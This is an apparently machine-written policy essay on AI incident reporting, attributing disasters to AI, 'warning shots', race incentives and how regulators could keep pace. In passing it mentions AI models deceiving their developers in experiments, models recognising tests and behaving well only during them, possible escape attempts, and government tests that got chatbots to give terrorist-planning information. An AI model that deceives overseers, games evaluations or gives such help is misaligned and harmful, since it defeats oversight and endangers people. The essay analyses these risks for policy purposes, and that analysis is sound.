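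Laws that make companies report incidents could shorten such delays, but many have gaps. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. Five cases qualified for escalation and two for a lesser alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, qualified for neither.

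Harms that build up from many small events are harder to catch. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image would score low on a severity scale, so a rule applied to one incident at a time would miss the problem. Gomez and colleagues also criticise California's frontier safety law. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the company without permission, this counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never find out whether it did.

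Companies also have little to lose by staying silent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Heavier penalties might not help, though. Hoefer points out that a candid report gives a plaintiff or prosecutor a record of exactly what a company knew and when.

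In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a broader definition. It covers any significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaks its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. If developers follow the guidance, officials could learn of a fault before it causes a disaster.

### Attributing it to AI

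In November 2026 a US cabinet member suggested that AI was behind a disruption it probably didn't cause. A communications failure on 13 November grounded flights across the country for nearly five hours, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Microsoft and several large banks had failures around the same time. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then told Fox News that a technology expert thought AI could be responsible. Mullin did not name the expert or offer any technical evidence.

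The next day the Federal Aviation Administration switched off its new routers, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*. On 30 November the agency's main communications contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. False alarms like this could weaken oversight by making it easier to dismiss the next official who blames AI.

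People could also fail to blame AI for a disaster it caused. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment causes patient deaths in dozens of hospitals. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would already believe another explanation.

A pandemic would be even harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped someone design it. The best evidence would be a record of the attacker's conversations with a model, but the AI company might have deleted it. If the attacker ran the model on a private computer, no company would have a record.

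Ordinary cyberattacks are easier to recognise than AI-assisted ones. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Victims found their files encrypted and a ransom demand on the screen. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might see the damage just as quickly but probably wouldn't see AI's part in it.

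### Drawing a lesson

Even people who agree that AI caused a disaster may disagree about the remedy. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people learn from a disaster only if they already have an explanation for it, and that everyone else is shocked for a while and then moves on. They point to experiments in which AI models deceived their developers. Many safety researchers had expected such a result to cause alarm, but they ended up arguing over what it meant.

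The history of drug regulation supports a weaker version of this claim. In 1937 the American public didn't need a theory of drug safety to understand that a medicine had poisoned children, but the officials and senators behind the new law already knew where the old one failed. So it may be enough for a few well-placed people to have the explanation ready.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, warns that companies too could explain a disaster in a way that justifies going faster. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI's help, a company might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the company might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

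Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds responded to AI-enabled cyber threats by asking the government to deploy defensive AI tools faster. They also asked for strong security standards for AI agents, so politicians can call for more AI and more oversight at the same time.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives two precedents for a poor response to a shock. After COVID-19, governments did little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic. US officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so. A politician who already wanted to ban superhuman AI might use a minor AI disaster in the same way. In both precedents, what powerful people already wanted seems to have mattered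 more than the facts of the shock.

#### Why a shock might speed up a race

The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 alarmed Americans, and the United States responded by spending far more on research. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* calls the launch the warning shot that set off the space race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build AI with human-level general abilities, explains how fear can fail to slow such a race. Each developer compares the value of going first with the value of going second. In simplified form, the advantage of going first is

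$$A = (V - r_1 D) - (S - r_2 D) = V - S + (r_2 - r_1)D$$

Here $V$ is the value of winning, $S$ is the value of coming second, and $D$ is this developer's loss from a disaster, whoever causes it. The chance of a disaster is $r_1$ if this developer goes first and $r_2$ if its rival does.

Suppose $V$ is 100, $S$ is 0 and both risks are 20 percent. Then $A$ is 100 whether a disaster's cost, $D$, is 50 or 500, because $D$ cancels out when the risks are equal. If the developer thinks its own risk is 10 percent and its rival's is 30 percent, $A$ rises from 110 to 200 when $D$ rises from 50 to 500. A shock that made two developers expect a disaster to cost more could therefore make each more eager to go first, if each thought itself the more careful.

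The calculation changes if a rule stops both developers, since each then avoids the expected loss. This may be why the heads of several AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said in an interview that the companies know safeguards are necessary but don't want to fall behind a competitor that has none (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). The model also allows for a shock severe enough to make governments impose liability on developers, which would change the payoffs directly.

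#### A test that may be too strict

One framework that circulates among AI safety researchers lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough, sudden and surprising, and it must make a strong impression and appear to be caused by AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would make a strong impression, but people might not attribute it to AI, and governments would probably want AI's help in fighting it. A successful military use of AI would mostly make other armies want the same capability. Proponents of the framework think there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

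They are probably right if an adequate response means halting frontier development. But a regulator can gain powers without the public turning against the technology. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. The agency needed no public campaign against pipelines, and it could act that quickly because it already had authority over pipeline security.

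### Preparing proposals in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues, of the British policy institute Chatham House, make the fullest case for preparing before a shock. They think binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible now, largely because the United States and China put national advantage first, but that a crisis might briefly make it possible. After comparing the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, they conclude that governments responding to crises mostly use existing institutions and rarely create working ones from scratch. They recommend drafting treaties in separate modules that governments could combine to suit the crisis. They also recommend giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and agreeing beforehand on what would trigger emergency powers.

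The main example given of a ready draft is a US-led plan to phase down HFCs, the refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs. The plan was drafted years before governments reached agreement in 2016, which shows that a draft can remain useful until the politics change. But no disaster produced that agreement, so the example is weak evidence about crises.

Several proposals for overseeing AI already exist. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, models a reporting system on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing each frontier system, developers would write a "national security case" arguing that it is safe, and they would report any event that weakened one of the case's claims. Congress has a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*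 (2026) describes. Anthropic has written its own bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

| Proposal | Reporting deadline | Government power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's incident regime | 24 hours after discovery | Investigate, and require developers to improve security | Covers publicly released systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Excludes structured tests and systems not offered to others |
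| Anthropic's bill | 72 hours, for outside evaluators | Ask a federal judge to halt a release | Applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

Probably none of these proposals would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an OpenAI test and involved unreleased models. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the Kill Switch Act within days of learning what had caused the breach, yet Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Having a proposal ready saves time, but someone still has to check whether it covers what happened.

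The people who prepare a proposal also shape the eventual law. Anthropic's bill would let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. It would also prevent any federal agency except the Commerce Department from ordering a developer to stop releasing a model. Both provisions may be justified, but a legislature in a hurry would be relying on a regulated company to have written a fair bill.

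Planning can also help people outside government. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo written for an event in early 2026, urges people who work on AI policy to decide in detail what they would do if AI suddenly became the world's most important issue. Some of them reportedly found this kind of planning useful when the Hugging Face breach happened. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it rests on their own impressions.

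### Expertise outside the government

The companies that build frontier AI models employ most of the people who understand them and control most of the computers needed to test them. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the €1 billion that the European Union allocated to enforcing its AI Act with an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

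A shock could make it harder for government to hire safety engineers. A company that has just had an accident will pay more to keep its own, and other companies will be hiring staff to deal with new rules. Some engineers might leave for government out of conviction, but public salaries would limit how many could afford to stay.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) therefore recommends that governments build this capacity now while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. A piece in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly argues that if the US government lacks technical staff when a dangerous new capability appears, its only choices may be to crack down on the technology or to accept it. With enough skilled staff, it could choose something in between, such as restricting one dangerous use.

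This advice is sensible but politically difficult, since voters seldom reward preparation. Britain's early spending on its testing institute shows that a government can prepare anyway.

### A budget that grows more slowly than the task

Suppose a shock persuades a legislature to increase an AI testing agency's budget tenfold over two years. Suppose also that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, keeps doubling every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. Two years contain six doublings, so task length grows by $2^6$, or 64-fold. If ability grows in line with the budget and difficulty in line with task length, the agency's relative capacity, the ratio of the two, changes by a factor of

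$$\frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

The agency's budget has grown tenfold, but its relative capacity has fallen to less than a sixth of its former level. At this rate, the budget increase offsets only about 13 months of AI progress.

Task length is only a rough proxy for the difficulty of oversight. An examiner doesn't have to repeat a model's work to check it, and a model that can do a week's work isn't necessarily five times as dangerous as one that can do a day's. Researchers also measure task length mostly on software problems, which leaves out much of what a regulator must consider, such as how many people use a model and what it can control. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, in which case oversight could become difficult faster than task length grows.

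The result changes a lot if difficulty rises more slowly than task length. If difficulty is proportional to task length raised to the power $\beta$, relative capacity changes by a factor of $10/64^{\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, difficulty rises only eightfold and the agency's relative capacity grows by 25 percent. With $\beta$ at 0.75, it falls by more than half. The break-even value is about 0.55. Nobody has measured $\beta$, so the example shows only that a large budget increase can fall short.

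Money doesn't buy ability at a constant rate either. An agency that grows tenfold in two years will consist mostly of new staff.

Legislative delay makes the problem worse. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction, and the Homeland Security Department would have 90 days after enactment to write rules. If a law passed nine months after a shock and its rules took three more, AI systems might by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long as they could at the time of the shock. Rules that specified a particular test might already be out of date, but a general power to demand records would still be useful.

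### AI tools for regulators

Regulators could use AI to keep up with the systems they oversee. Suppose an examiner has 1,000 records of an agent's test runs, ten of which contain dangerous behaviour, and each record takes an hour to read. An AI tool might flag nine of the ten dangerous records and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. The examiner would then spend about 59 hours reading instead of 1,000, but would miss one dangerous record.

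If reading takes up half of an agency's time, the tool's 17-fold reduction in reading time makes the agency only about 1.9 times as productive overall. In the budget example, the agency would have about 30 percent of its original relative capacity instead of 16 percent.

The tool may also share a weakness with the model it is checking, especially if the same company built both. If the tool caught only five of the ten dangerous records, the examiner would still have about 55 to read and would notice nothing unusual. Reading 100 unflagged records at random would reveal a missed case only a little over 40 percent of the time. The agency would do better to insert records it already knows are dangerous and see whether the tool finds them. It would still need its own experts to create those records, even though AI tools can help them review many more.

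### Four kinds of shock

The effect of a larger shock would also depend on its type. The table gives the likely direction of change for the civilian agency that oversees AI models. These are judgements based on earlier crises, and no country has yet had an AI shock on this scale.

| Shock | Legal authority | Expertise | Resources | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at a developer | Rise | Unclear | Rise | Rise, unless the agency had cleared the model |
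| Deliberate attack using AI | Small rise, with more going to security agencies | Fall, if staff move to security work | Small rise | Brief rise |
| Market or employment crash | Little change | Possible rise | Fall | Fall |
| AI incident during an international conflict | Fall | Fall, as the military recruits experts | Unclear | Unclear |

An accident at a developer is the shock most likely to strengthen oversight. If one company's model caused sudden harm, the public would know whom to blame, as it did after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The main danger is that the agency would share the blame if it had tested the model and found nothing wrong. The company would also hold most of the evidence, so the agency might need a new legal power to investigate.

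After a deliberate attack using AI, people would blame the attacker first. The response might be to check who uses AI models and what they ask for, which would do nothing about a model that pursues aims of its own. Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office have shown how such an attack might begin. Within 12 hours, the agency got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce information that could help plan terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the tests, is planning hearings. OpenAI replied that the tests used an older version of ChatGPT.

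An economic crash would probably do the least for the oversight of AI models. Unemployment would add to public anger, but it can rise for years without a single dramatic event. Tax revenue would fall just when the government had to support people out of work. Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a crisis that hurt every major power equally would give them all a reason to cooperate, and that central banks already know how to work together. But central banks would probably tighten the rules on how banks use AI, not on how developers build it.

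A crash could still improve an agency's relative capacity if it slowed AI development. Suppose the agency's budget fell by 20 percent but the doubling time for task length rose from four months to twelve. After a year, its relative capacity would be 40 percent of what it had been. With a steady budget and the old doubling time, it would be 12.5 percent. Laid-off engineers might also become easier to hire.

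An AI incident during an international conflict would be the most dangerous kind for independent oversight. A government at war has reasons to keep its AI failures secret, and critics of its AI programme may look disloyal. Reporting rules often exempt military systems, so Gomez and colleagues had to discard a case of military AI targeting, however serious it was. The state as a whole might gain AI experts, as it gained nuclear experts in the 1940s, but they would be building weapons or working in secret.

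### When no smaller disaster comes first

*If Anyone Builds It* disputes the hope that an AI disaster people survive would be a useful warning shot before one they can't survive. It argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it, so any earlier disaster would have to come from a weaker system. The public might then fix the weaker system's faults and learn nothing about the larger danger.

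Others who fear the same outcome are more optimistic. They argue that politicians can be persuaded without a disaster because advanced AI threatens their own lives, whereas most safety laws address dangers to other people. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had tested one. The comparison is not very reassuring, since the first governments to understand that potential built the weapons. After World War II, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms.

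There are also reasons to expect smaller failures first. Developers replace their models often, and a model can be excellent at hacking but poor at long-term planning, so an attempt to escape human control might well be clumsy. The incidents of 2026 make partial failures look more likely, but they don't guarantee a failure large enough to change policy.

Smaller shocks would give governments several chances to respond. If each had an independent 33 percent chance of strengthening oversight, at least one of three would do so about 70 percent of the time. But if people got used to AI incidents and the chance halved after each shock, the figure would fall to about 49 percent.

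Governments have sometimes acted on AI without a disaster. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, traces many national AI strategies and international discussions to the release of ChatGPT, which surprised people but caused no catastrophe. The covert chatbot tests led to plans for hearings, though no real attack had occurred. Neither response produced legal powers as strong as those the FDA gained after the deaths of 1937. Still, tests and staff that a government pays for now would be useful whether or not a survivable disaster comes first.
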